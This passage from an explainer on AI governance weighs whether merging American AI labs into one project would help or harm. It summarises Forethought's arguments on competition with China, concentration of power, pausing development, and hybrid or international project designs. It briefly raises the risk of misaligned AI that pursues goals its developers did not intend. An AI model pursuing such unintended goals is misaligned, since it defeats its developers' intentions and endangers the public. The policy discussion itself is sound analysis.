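A merger would reduce competition among American labs, but it could increase or reduce competition with China. Forethought explains that if the United States combined its chips in one project, it might gain a bigger lead and could use it to pause when AI became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to defend a pause.

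Forethought's best guess, which it stresses is very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. This conclusion depends on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher should give more weight to accidents and to time for safety work, and might favour a single project.

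Forethought also thought it "pretty feasible" for governments to regulate the bad effects of competition between Western labs. That looks less feasible now than it did in 2024, because the White House Accord is voluntary and does not limit speed. If governments can't regulate several labs, the case for merging them becomes stronger, but those governments may also fail to design a single project whose leaders remain accountable.

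Even a successful American merger would leave the unilateralist's curse in place. It could absorb xAI, but DeepSeek and Mistral would remain outside it.

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of both arrangements. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several labs could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This second plan resembles the rule in the example that required two of three labs to agree. It stops one lab from acting alone and keeps several independent opinions, as long as the central body listens to more than one lab.

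Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would run together. If China joined, the project would address foreign competition more directly than a merger of American labs would. It would also leave fewer independent labs able to expose abuses, so a lot would depend on whether the member governments could restrain one another.
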